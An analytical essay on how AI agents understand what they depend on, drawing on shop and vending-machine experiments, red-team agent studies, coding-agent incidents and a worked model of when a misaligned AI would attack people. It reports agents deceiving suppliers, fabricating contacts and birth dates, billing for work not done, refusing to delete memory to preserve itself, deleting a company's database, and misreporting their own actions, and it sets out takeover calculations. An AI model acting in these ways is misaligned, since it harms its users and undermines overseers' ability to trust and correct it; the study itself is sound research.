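The best evidence of how AI systems deal with suppliers, customers and money comes from much smaller businesses. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers on Slack. It could email Andon Labs to ask for someone to restock the shop.

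Claudius was good at finding unusual products, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what they cost. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. After an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

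On March 31, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with a woman at Andon Labs named Sarah, who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person, at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it said it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

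When Claudius threatened to break off relations with Andon Labs over restocking, nobody had made clear to it that Andon Labs was also the shop's wholesaler. Carrying out the threat would have cut off its supply of goods. Its email tool also couldn't reach any outside company. Claudius knew about one of the services Andon Labs provided and had no way to tell that the others came from the same company. This case is small and artificial, and Anthropic had set up the deception, but hidden links between suppliers are also common in real supply chains.

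For the second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes, the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 and gave Claudius better tools. By the end, the business had few weeks in which it lost money and had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic changed many things at once, so it is hard to know how much each one helped, but these are the main changes it reports:

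| Problem | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selling below cost | The inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid | Fewer sales at a loss |
| Low prices and unrealistic delivery dates | Claudius had to research both before answering | Higher prices and longer, more realistic waits |
| Customers who might not pay | A tool for collecting payment before ordering | Less risk of being cheated |
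| Too many discounts | A second AI agent as chief executive | About 80% fewer discounts, but three times as many refunds |

Seymour Cash, the AI agent acting as chief executive, was not much help. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and on some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and had the same blind spots. Asking another copy of itself would therefore be a poor way for an AI to check its beliefs about its dependencies.

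The changes that worked gave Claudius a relevant fact or made it look one up. Sonnet 3.7 could surely have explained that a shop shouldn't sell below cost, but it hadn't checked what its own stock had cost. The agents in PhysMent had a similar weakness when they knew the physics but didn't take the measurements.

Both agents remained easy to fool and weak on the law. They were ready to agree on a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, offered somebody a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), when Wall Street Journal reporters got their own machine, they talked the agent into giving away all its stock, and the business went bankrupt.

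People also continued to deliver the goods, fill the shelves, approve purchases and help the agents with difficult customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar arrangement at the seven vending machines the company had installed by then. If an agent asked, the company's staff might help with ordering and restocking for a fee. An agent that pays this fee can see that it needs people to handle the goods, but it receives no bill from the engineers who keep its software running.

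### A simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests the same skills in a simulation. An agent starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can from one vending machine, which costs $2 a day. It finds wholesalers on the internet and negotiates with them by email. Another language model writes their replies. Some wholesalers try to cheat, deliveries arrive late, and a trusted supplier may go out of business, so the agent needs a backup supplier.

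The instructions mention one of the agent's own dependencies. According to the summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, they set a price of $100 for every million tokens the agent writes. Because the agent is given this price, the test doesn't show whether it would have thought to ask about it.

Current models do much better than those of a year ago:

| Model | Average balance after a year, to the nearest $100 |
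|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (best in November 2025) | $5,500 |

The last figure comes from *Vending-Bench* (2026), a research brief on the test. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, which leaves models a lot of room to improve. The best models work steadily all year and find good prices by bargaining persistently or looking for better suppliers.

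Some AI systems bargain dishonestly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. This lie only works if the supplier can't see the real invoices, so the model could evidently reason about what another firm knew.

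Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in a test of running a vending machine for a year, although it is one of the strongest models overall. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, says the model recognized the test and remembered details from the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model suspected a trap. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than its rivals for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score.

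Fable was partly right, since the designers put the bankruptcies there on purpose. But its score is weak evidence of how it would respond to losing a supplier it believed was real.

### Real customers

AI agents have done worse with real money. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing and used about $2,800 worth of computing, more than their combined starting money of $2,100. One billed strangers over $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Most of the models chose to spend most of the time asleep.

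Andon Labs ran a more careful version in late November and early December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money, even before computing costs. Astra attempted little and sold nothing, so it lost the least, an average of $89 per business. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising. Its business selling same-day funeral programs made two sales and lost $503, the largest loss listed on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page.

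Most human founders would probably also have lost money in a new business's first three days, so the experiment is more useful for the dependencies it exposed. Every sale came through Google Ads, so a single company could have cut off all the customers. When asked for a date of birth on some websites' sign-up forms, Neon twice made one up, while Fable refused to. Astra wouldn't accept terms of service on a business's behalf, and it asked for human help 21 times. Much of the economy is set up for accounts held by people with a legal identity, and an agent may discover this only when it reaches the form. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed the lease for a café that an AI agent runs in Stockholm.

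### From a shop to a supply chain

Running a shop well requires some of the skills an AI would need to understand its economic support, such as keeping track of its money, noticing when a supplier becomes unreliable and having a replacement ready. The rise in Vending-Bench 2 scores is reasonable evidence that models are getting better at all of these.

But a shopkeeper needs to know very little about the supply chain beyond the nearest wholesaler. An agent can sell cola profitably for a year without learning where the aluminum for the cans comes from, because the wholesaler handles that and includes the cost in the price. When a supplier in the simulation fails, the agent can search for another and email it. For advanced chips, there may be no other supplier, and if an AI had killed or disabled the people who worked for the suppliers, nobody would be there to fill its orders.

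The agent also doesn't depend on the shop to keep running. When the vending machine Claude ran at the Wall Street Journal went bankrupt, Claude was unaffected because Anthropic's income didn't depend on the machine's sales. An agent could manage a business's suppliers very well without ever considering who supplied the computers it was running on, and its score wouldn't reveal this.

Andon Labs could fairly easily bring its simulation closer to the problem by having two of the wholesalers secretly buy from the same factory, with hints in their delivery dates and invoices. An agent that used one wholesaler as a backup for the other would appear to have a robust supply chain until the factory closed. It would be useful to know how many current models would notice the shared factory before it closed.

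## Agents that damaged what they relied on

An agent might describe a dependency correctly when asked, then break it while working on something else. In 2026, researchers, companies and users reported agents that cut off their own email, ended their own sessions or tried to stop every program they could reach. These accidents were small and involved only software, but they are the closest thing to direct evidence of how agents treat what they rely on.

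An agent could do this kind of damage for at least three reasons:

- ignorance: it didn't know that it relied on the thing it damaged
- oversight: it knew, but didn't use this knowledge when it chose what to do
- indifference: it knew and considered the loss, but had no reason to preserve itself

Dependence on people would restrain an AI only if none of these applied. They also have different remedies, and asking the agent beforehand what its action would do could partly tell them apart:

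| Reason | The agent's answer beforehand | What would probably help |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Wrong | Better information |
| Oversight | Right | A reminder just before it acts |
| Indifference | Right | Only limits on what it can do |

A log may not show whether an agent damaged something it relied on because it overlooked the dependency or because it didn't care. But indifference is a poor explanation when an agent stops itself in the middle of a task, because even an agent that cares only about the task has to keep running until it finishes.

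### An agent that reset its own email

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six AI agents and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat, files and a command line. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6.

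Each agent had a rented virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage and could use email and the chat service Discord. It could run commands freely on its machine and rewrite the files that held its memory and instructions. The models ran elsewhere, so an agent could wreck its mail, its memory or its machine without harming the model.

One researcher, who was not Ash's owner, asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but then revealed that a secret existed, so the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. As the researcher kept pressing, Ash looked for alternatives and proposed resetting the whole email account on its machine, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved, then approved again when Ash asked for confirmation.

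The reset wiped the email setup on Ash's machine, so Ash lost access to its mail. The message containing the secret was still in the mailbox at Proton, the email provider, where Ash's owner could see it, but Ash reported that the secret was gone. The mail software had taken a long time to get working, and the owner had to reinstall it by hand.

Ash clearly did not know where the email was kept. It is less clear whether it understood what it would lose. Shapira and colleagues think it didn't, and compare the case to the frame problem, the classic AI problem of working out what an action will change and what it won't. But Ash called the reset "nuclear" and asked for confirmation, so it probably had some idea that the step was drastic.

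Another possibility is that Ash didn't care about losing its email. It didn't need to keep its email to chat or to carry out the request, and a person was urging it on. The next day, Ash published a post about the affair that included the lesson "Nuclear options work," evidently still unaware that this one had failed.

### Loops and a full mailbox

The researchers also tried to make the agents waste resources. They got the idea when two agents seemed to be stuck answering each other, and their owner panicked and shut down Flux. It turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going. The researchers then made four attempts to cause a real loop:

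1. They asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. It checked for about three minutes, decided the files were stable and stopped.
2. They asked Ash to write the time of each check into a file, and to watch whether that file went out of date. Ash started two background programs with no stopping point and announced that the setup was complete.
3. They asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with its supposed twin. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.
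4. They told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages. The two did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

In the second attempt, the study's clearest example of oversight, the researcher asked Ash what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources and be hard to stop later, but it then left both programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

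Flux's mistake was a failure of self-locating knowledge. It had the messages, with its own user ID attached, but misidentified who had written them. SAD tests whether models can recognize their own writing, but a chat server shared with other agents is a more confusing setting for this.

The nine-day conversation would have cost $6 at $100 per million tokens, the price in the instructions for Vending-Bench 2. An owner could easily miss a bill that small, so the agents might have continued for months if nobody had looked.

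In another test, a researcher asked Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations, and each began keeping a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent more than ten emails in a row with attachments of about 10 megabytes, until the mail server stopped working. The agents didn't warn their owner that they were using more and more storage.

Ignorance is probably enough to explain the full mailbox. Ten of these attachments take up about 100 megabytes, half a percent of an agent's 20 gigabytes of storage. The limit was somewhere in the email system, so an agent that checked its disk would presumably have found plenty of room. It couldn't have stopped the emails from arriving, but it could have told its owner about them.

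### Did the agents lack a self-model?

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked the self-model needed to recognize reliably when a task was beyond them or when to hand it to their owner. They use a scale of autonomy from level 0 to level 5. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined parts of a task by itself. An agent at level 3 also notices when it can't handle a task and asks a person to take over. In their view, the OpenClaw agents understood their situation at level 2 but took actions suited to level 4, such as installing software and changing their own configuration.

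This describes the agents' behavior fairly well, but "no self-model" seems too strong. Ash stopped by itself in the first loop test and, when asked, predicted the trouble with its background programs. It also worked out exactly why Flux was confused, though it didn't step in to help. The agents had some of the relevant knowledge but often failed to use it. If that is the main problem, a well-timed reminder might help them more than additional documentation.

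Ash also protected its memory file. It had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them complained and then rejected each remedy as too small. Ash removed the researchers' names from its memory and agreed to leave the chat server. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but kept replying when somebody new addressed it. When the researcher demanded that it delete its whole memory file, Ash first offered to do so and then refused, because it would "cease existing as a coherent agent." It kept refusing even after another agent argued that losing a memory file is not the same as dying.

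This counts against complete indifference, although Ash may only have been repeating how AI characters talk in fiction. It also suggests that an agent can try to preserve itself and still be wrong about what it needs. Ash would have kept running without the memory file it chose to protect, but not without its virtual machine, Moonshot AI's service or the people who paid for them. It had been willing to leave the server where it met most of those people, and its owner had to tell it to stay, which it agreed to at once.

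The researchers designed the study to find weaknesses, so it gives little evidence of how common they are. One success is enough to prove that a weakness exists, and the researchers didn't record every failed attempt. People started most of the agents' actions. In a later version of the study, Shapira and colleagues add that they gave the agents more access than OpenClaw does by default and ignored its security advice to keep strangers away from an agent's chat channels. A more careful owner would have prevented several of these accidents without changing the models.

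### Agents that ended their own sessions

Coding agents cause similar accidents even when nobody is trying to trick them. An agent often has to stop a program it started earlier and no longer needs. One common way is to search the list of running programs for a word and stop every match. The software that runs the agent is also on that list, so a search that is too broad will stop the agent too.

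*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials that ended early because the agent stopped its own process. The researchers had coding agents rebuild the software that a laboratory uses to study how fruit flies walk. In one of the seven stages, an agent had up to six hours to train a program that finds 21 points on a fly's body. In both trials, Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, issued a command to stop some processes, and the command's search pattern also matched its own.

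Users of other coding tools have reported the same accident. At least one agent made the mistake twice, because the only sign of it was a message that a tool had been interrupted.

Claude Opus 4.6 could almost certainly have explained that a coding agent is itself a running program and that a broad process search might match it. It may not have known the exact name of its own process, but it could have checked the list of matches before stopping them. It seems most likely that the model overlooked the risk, partly because it didn't know some of the details. Indifference seems unlikely, since ending the session also ended the work that the command was supposed to help.

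These two trials are better evidence than the email reset because the researchers wanted the agents to succeed. They also show that general knowledge may help little. The agent missed the step from "this command stops matching programs" to "I am a matching program," which is about as short as self-locating reasoning can be.

### A command to stop everything

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) reports a much broader command. It describes an internal model built to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI paused use of the model after it took unwanted actions, then added safeguards. To test them, the company replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved.

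In one replay, many of the model's file searches got stuck and every command it entered hung. The model then issued `kill -9 -1`, which tells the computer to stop every process the user has permission to stop. The command timed out and did not run. OpenAI classed the attempt as one of the low-severity incidents the new safeguards had missed.

Schmalbach's *An OpenAI Model Tried `kill -9 -1` When Its Shell Hung* explains what the command could have done. The 9 stands for a signal that programs can't block or ignore, so they get no chance to save their work. The -1 stands for every process except the first one on the system and, on Linux, the process that issued the command. The command's reach would have depended on the model's permissions. It might have stopped little besides the stuck searches if the model had its own isolated account, but if the model shared an account with other jobs,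 those would have stopped too.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the command would have damaged anything the model relied on. The model's weights were probably running on other machines. The software that connected the model to this one may have been within the command's reach. If the command had damaged that software, the model would have kept running but lost its ability to act on the machine.

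People often do much the same when a computer freezes, by holding down the power button. Every command was hanging, so the model had little to lose on that machine. It also couldn't easily have checked what else was running, because listing the processes requires a command too. That makes ignorance more forgivable here than in the fly experiments, but it's also a good reason to pause and ask someone. OpenAI doesn't give the model's reasoning at that moment, so we can't tell whether the model overlooked the risk to its own session or judged it acceptable.

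### A database that belonged to somebody else

The agent lost nothing in the best-known accident of this kind. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was using an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the agent ran into a problem with its login credentials during a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway.

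That volume held both the company's live database and its backups. The agent deleted them all with one call to Railway's system, according to PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane, whose account appears in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The OECD incident record *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS at first had to use a three-month-old backup, and Railway later restored the missing data.

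The agent told Crane afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it hadn't read Railway's documentation. This is weak evidence of what happened before the deletion, because a model can write a plausible explanation from the log alone. The agent also confessed to breaking a rule against destructive git commands. Git is a tool for tracking code, and deleting a disk at a hosting company isn't a git command, so the agent may have confessed to a violation it didn't commit.

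The guess was plausible but wrong. The staging environment and the live system looked separate, but one volume connected them. The backups were on that volume too, so they offered no protection, much as a second hosting company offers none if both companies depend on the same lender.

Cursor and Claude carried on working as before, so self-preservation had nothing to do with this accident. But the mistake closely resembles the one in the fly experiments. In both, the agent issued a command without first checking what it would affect, and the command affected more than the agent had assumed. If agents are this careless with their users' property, their carelessness with their own sessions doesn't need a special explanation, such as a lack of interest in survival. This is the best reason to explain the coding cases by ignorance and oversight rather than indifference.

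The setup was also at fault. Railway told Chandler that the agent had a token with full permissions and had used an old interface that lacked the usual delay before a deletion. In March, a Claude Code agent had deleted the database of the education site DataTalks.Club while trying to clean up duplicates it had created by mistake. The owner recovered the data within 24 hours, then added backups and deletion protection but did not change the agent.

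### How typical these accidents are

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) looked at a much less selective sample, 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents for real work. Mistakes in operating the computer, such as wrong paths and malformed commands, were the rarest kind of failure, at 2.87%. The agents corrected about a fifth of these mistakes themselves, because the command line often shows an error straight away, but an agent that has just ended its own session can't respond to an error.

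In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) reviewed 16,586 user reports on GitHub and confirmed 547 failures that had harmed somebody's work or put it at risk. In 134 of them, an agent had destroyed data, code or system files without permission. In only 24 had it broken the machine or the software release system, and in 14 it had used up computing resources. These last two groups are the closest to self-damage, and together they make up at most 7% of the failures.

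One of the 14 looks like another oversight. An agent noticed a process using about four processor cores (401% CPU), then started several more servers on the same machine.

The true share of self-damage could be higher than 7%, because people are more likely to complain about a lost database, which can destroy weeks of work, than about a session they can restart in a minute. Al Hasan and Biswas also left out six agent frameworks because most of the complaints there concerned tools rather than models, and an agent that has stopped itself can look like a broken tool. But people also don't report the cases where an agent checked a command, saw that it would affect the agent itself, and chose a narrower one. Neither study gives a rate for self-damage, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its model tried anything similar.

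*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined why agents fail in general, using 1,794 complete runs by seven models on a standard set of command-line tasks, with more than 63,000 steps in total. It attributes most failures to epistemic errors, which roughly means that the agent was wrong about its situation or didn't check it. These errors usually began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. They could reflect either ignorance or oversight, and the study doesn't distinguish between the two. The tasks were also ordinary computing jobs, so the results give little information about whether an agent would try to preserve itself.

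### From software to power and chips

None of these agents damaged a generator, a cooling pump or a chip factory, so it is hard to know how much their mistakes would carry over to physical dependencies. Agents could plausibly handle those either better or worse.

An AI could spend months planning a drastic act, which should make it less likely to overlook something it already knows. The extra time would help less with gaps in its knowledge. However long the Cursor agent had thought, it would still have needed to read the documentation to learn how Railway's volumes worked.

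Feedback would be much worse for the slow dependencies. Ash lost its mail at once and still drew the wrong lesson.

The software accidents were also easy to repair, mostly because people were there to do it. Ash's owner reinstalled its mail, Railway's staff recovered the database, and a user can open a new session when an agent closes its own. An agent that learned from these incidents might reasonably conclude that somebody always fixes the damage.

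## How a wrong estimate could lead to self-defeating harm

An AI can know that it depends on people and still underestimate how much, and acting on that miscalculation could defeat its own goals. An agent that ends its own session by mistake loses very little, because a user can open a new one. But if an AI killed the people who run the power grid, nobody would be left to restart the AI.

Writers on AI takeover often set this possibility aside. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI trying to take power sees a realistic chance of success and is "at least decently well-calibrated", meaning its confidence roughly matches how often it is right. The essay adds that readers can relax these assumptions. Simple arithmetic is enough to show what happens without the assumption of good calibration.

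### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and it is only an illustration. Suppose a misaligned AI is deciding whether to attack people. Let

- p be the chance that the attack succeeds
- s be the chance, in the AI's estimate, that everything it needs to keep running then survives
- W be the value to the AI of winning and surviving
- V be the value to the AI of not attacking, including anything it expects to gain by cooperating or waiting

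The AI gets nothing if the attack fails, or if it wins and then stops running. It therefore attacks if

p × s × W > V.

Let p be 0.5, W be 100 and V be 20. The AI lists ten things it needs, such as electricity, cooling and spare parts, and gives each a 95% chance of lasting until the AI can look after itself. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten last is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Attacking is then worth 0.5 × 0.60 × 100 = 30, which is more than V, so the AI attacks.

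Now suppose the AI has overlooked ten other supports, each as necessary and reliable as the ones it counted. The true value of s is then 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so attacking is worth only about 18, less than the 20 the AI would get by leaving people alone. Counting eighteen of the twenty supports would have been enough to show this, because that already brings the value of attacking just below 20.

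The AI loses only 2 points out of 20 by its own standards, so for it the mistake is small. The mistake is still a disaster for people, because the attack has a 50% chance of success whatever happens to the AI afterwards. There is a 32% chance that the attack succeeds and the AI then stops running too.

With these values of p and V, an AI will attack if W, the value of winning, is above about 67 when it counts ten supports, or above about 112 when it correctly counts twenty. Correcting the mistake therefore prevents an attack only if W is between those two values. Below that range the AI holds back either way, and above it the AI attacks even if it knows the true number.

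### Supports that fail together

Multiplying the chances assumes that the supports fail independently, which is unrealistic. At the other extreme, a single cause could destroy all of them or none. The chance that everything lasts would then be 95% however many supports there are, and attacking would be worth about 48. So if the 95% is right for each support, shared causes make a long list of supports more likely to survive intact. They also make backups less useful, as in the earlier example of two hosting companies with the same lender.

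But the 95% may well be wrong, because the attack could lower every support's chance at once. An AI might take its figures from ordinary years, when technicians, truck drivers and parts makers were all at work. If losing these people reduced each support's chance to 90%, the ten supports on the AI's list would give an s of only 0.35, and attacking would be worth 17. In this example, a modest error in every figure distorts the result as much as leaving out half the supports.

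Some of the things an AI depends on might last longer after an attack. For example, the AI could have more electricity if most other customers were gone. But a sudden fall in demand can also disturb a grid, as it did in Virginia in July 2026, so an AI that counted on the spare power could be wrong to think that losing the other customers would help it.

### Four kinds of error

There are at least four ways an AI could wrongly conclude that attacking is worth 30. In each row of this table, the AI lists ten supports and gives each a 95% chance.

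| Error | What the AI believes | What is true | What attacking is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed dependency | It needs ten supports | It needs twenty | 18 |
| A wrong size | Enough technicians will almost certainly survive | The chance of this is 50%, because it needs far more of them | 16 |
| A wrong delay | It can look after itself within a year | It needs two years, and each support has a 95% chance of lasting each year | 18 |
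| An overrated substitute | Three supports have backups, which raise their chance from 80% to 95% | The backups don't work | 18 |

An AI that listed only what its data center currently uses would miss any dependency that no data center handles today. For example, Planned Obsolescence points out that AI systems operating without people might have to protect themselves against geomagnetic storms and adapt to heat or pollution from their own factories.

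An AI may correctly list all ten of its supports but misjudge the chance for one of them. If the true chance for that support is below about 63%, attacking is no longer worthwhile, even if the other nine figures are correct.

The easiest mistake for the AI to make is probably misjudging how long it would take to replace its supports. Keeping ten supports going for two years is as hard as keeping twenty going for one, so the AI's estimate depends on how fast it can build replacements. People are bad at predicting how long large construction projects will take, and the AI would be attempting one that nobody has tried.

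Robots are the obvious example of a substitute that an AI could overrate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks, citing that year's AI Index, an annual report from Stanford. An AI that judged its robots by its own success with software would badly overrate them.

These errors can be small and still lead to harm if several occur together. An AI that missed five supports and overrated each of the fifteen by one percentage point would also attack when it shouldn't.

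### Errors that make an AI more cautious

An AI can also overestimate its dependence. If it believes it needs twenty supports but needs only ten, it values an attack at 18 and holds back, although the attack would be worth 30.

An AI that recognizes its own uncertainty may also hold back. Suppose it has found ten supports but thinks the true number is equally likely to be ten, twenty or forty. The average value of s across the three cases is 0.36, so attacking is worth 18.

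Uncertainty alone doesn't restrain an AI from attacking. If an AI thinks it is equally likely to have ten or twenty dependencies, it values attacking at about 24, slightly more than if it were sure it had fifteen. Its ignorance restrains it only if it suspects that its list of dependencies is much too short.

### Sensible decisions from bad estimates

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports an experiment on how language models make a decision with a similar structure but far lower stakes. The researchers offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 if it succeeded or lose $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to do any one of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining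 them all.

Every model overestimated its chances, but the models' decisions were roughly rational given those estimates. The AI in the worked example also makes a sensible choice based on a wrong estimate.

Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose, even though its stated confidence had fallen only a little. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. An equally risk-averse AI would require more than 20 before it attacked. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and continued to make almost no profit. An AI that attacked the people who maintained it would not get repeated attempts to learn from.

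Working longer on a task didn't reliably improve the models' estimates either. In a separate experiment with 499 longer programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked the models for a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved, but it also rose slowly on tasks they later failed.

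The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old. *Blind Spots* (2026) found the same tendency more recently on command-line tasks. Before starting, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their predictions, but not by enough, and the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. This is a little worrying, because running a power grid without people would be much harder than the tasks in either set.

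An AI's overconfidence about its skills is different from overconfidence about the things it depends on, but it would still contribute to two of the four errors. An AI that overrates its ability to learn chip-making will expect to replace people sooner than it can and will trust its substitutes too much.

Barkan and colleagues think that poor self-knowledge currently limits some of the risks from misaligned AI, because such an AI can't tell which risky actions will work. That is reasonable for p, the chance that the attack succeeds. If an AI overestimates p, its attack will probably fail, and people may then catch it. Overestimating s gives people no such protection, because the mistake shows only after the attack has succeeded.

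### Harm short of extinction

The same formula applies to smaller attacks. Suppose an AI wants to stop a competing system and considers disabling the power grid of the country where that system runs. Let p be 0.8, W be 40 and V still be 20. The AI thinks this would put five of its own supports at risk, each with a 95% chance of lasting, so s is 0.77 and the attack is worth about 25. If the country also makes parts that five other supports need, s is 0.60 and the attack is worth about 19.

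Assuming that the AI either survives or gets nothing is usually too simple for partial harm, because the AI might lose a third of its chips and carry on. In that case, s could stand for the share of the prize the AI expects to keep, and the comparison with V would work the same way.

Survivors can repair what the attack damaged, which raises s, but they can also look for the AI responsible and shut it down, which lowers p. An AI might count on the repairs without considering that frightened people may flee, stay home from work or switch off every data center they can reach.

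An AI would also need more detailed knowledge to predict how partial harm would affect it than to predict the effects of human extinction. To judge whether it could kill 1% of people without endangering itself, it would need to know which people it depended on. In her debate with Lee, Cotra asked how many people could die today without affecting AI systems, and neither of them knew. An AI with a rough idea of its dependence might therefore rule out extinction but wrongly conclude that it could survive a smaller attack.

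### How states miscalculate

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in human wars. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders ever fight when war is costly and both sides would be better off agreeing to the same outcome without it.

In his example, two players can divide $100 if they agree on a split. If they don't, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is worth $30 to each player, half of $100 minus the $20, so both would prefer any split that gave each at least $31. But if each player is certain of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split can satisfy both.

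Fearon thinks miscalculation only partly explains war. Rational leaders know that the other side may have information they lack, and both sides could avoid a war by sharing what they know. He argues that they fail to do so because each side has reasons to bluff or keep secrets.

In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders expected Russia to say this whether or not it meant to fight. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg."

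Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its own army had improved. But if Japan had announced these improvements, the Russians would have had no reason to believe it.

People who told an AI that it couldn't survive without them would have the same difficulty. They would have strong reason to say so even if it were false, and a misaligned AI would know this. So it might dismiss a true warning from the engineers who keep it running, much as Germany dismissed Russia's.

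Fearon's other main explanation is that two sides may find a deal they both prefer to war but not trust each other to keep it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies both explanations to AI. It argues that people and AI systems would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and the two sides may analyze the same evidence differently. Deals would also be fragile because AI systems would keep getting stronger. An AI that needs technicians today can promise to look after them, but they can't be sure it will keep that promise once robots can do their work.

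### Where the comparison fails

In Fearon's model, leaders know how much a war would harm their own side but are unsure about the enemy's strength and willingness to fight. An AI that misjudges its dependencies is wrong about how much a conflict would harm it, and its opponents may know this better than it does.

Suppose one of the model's two players is an AI that believes a fight would cost it $5, when the real cost is $20. It values a fight at $45 instead of $30. People still value a fight at $30, so they would be willing to give the AI up to $70. Any split that gave it between $45 and $70 would avoid a fight. Underestimating its dependence makes the AI demand more, but it doesn't rule out a deal.

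If people assume that the AI knows how much it needs them, they might offer it $35, which is more than it would get by fighting but less than it expects to get. The AI would then refuse and fight. People who rely too heavily on the argument from dependence could make this mistake.

Nobody has worked out how many people AI systems need, so the two sides couldn't settle that question by being honest with each other. An AI might also have all the relevant documents and draw the wrong conclusion from them. Fearon calls this kind of failure bounded rationality and leaves it out of his explanation because he wants to know how fully rational leaders can end up at war. It may matter more than secrecy when an AI is reasoning about the whole industrial economy.

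A state can usually negotiate with its enemy before attacking, but a misaligned AI may have nobody to negotiate with, because revealing its goals could lead its developer to shut it down.

Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems about as powerful as people, because conflict does less damage to a side that is much stronger. But even an AI that could defeat every army in the world could still harm itself by losing the technicians who repair its pumps.

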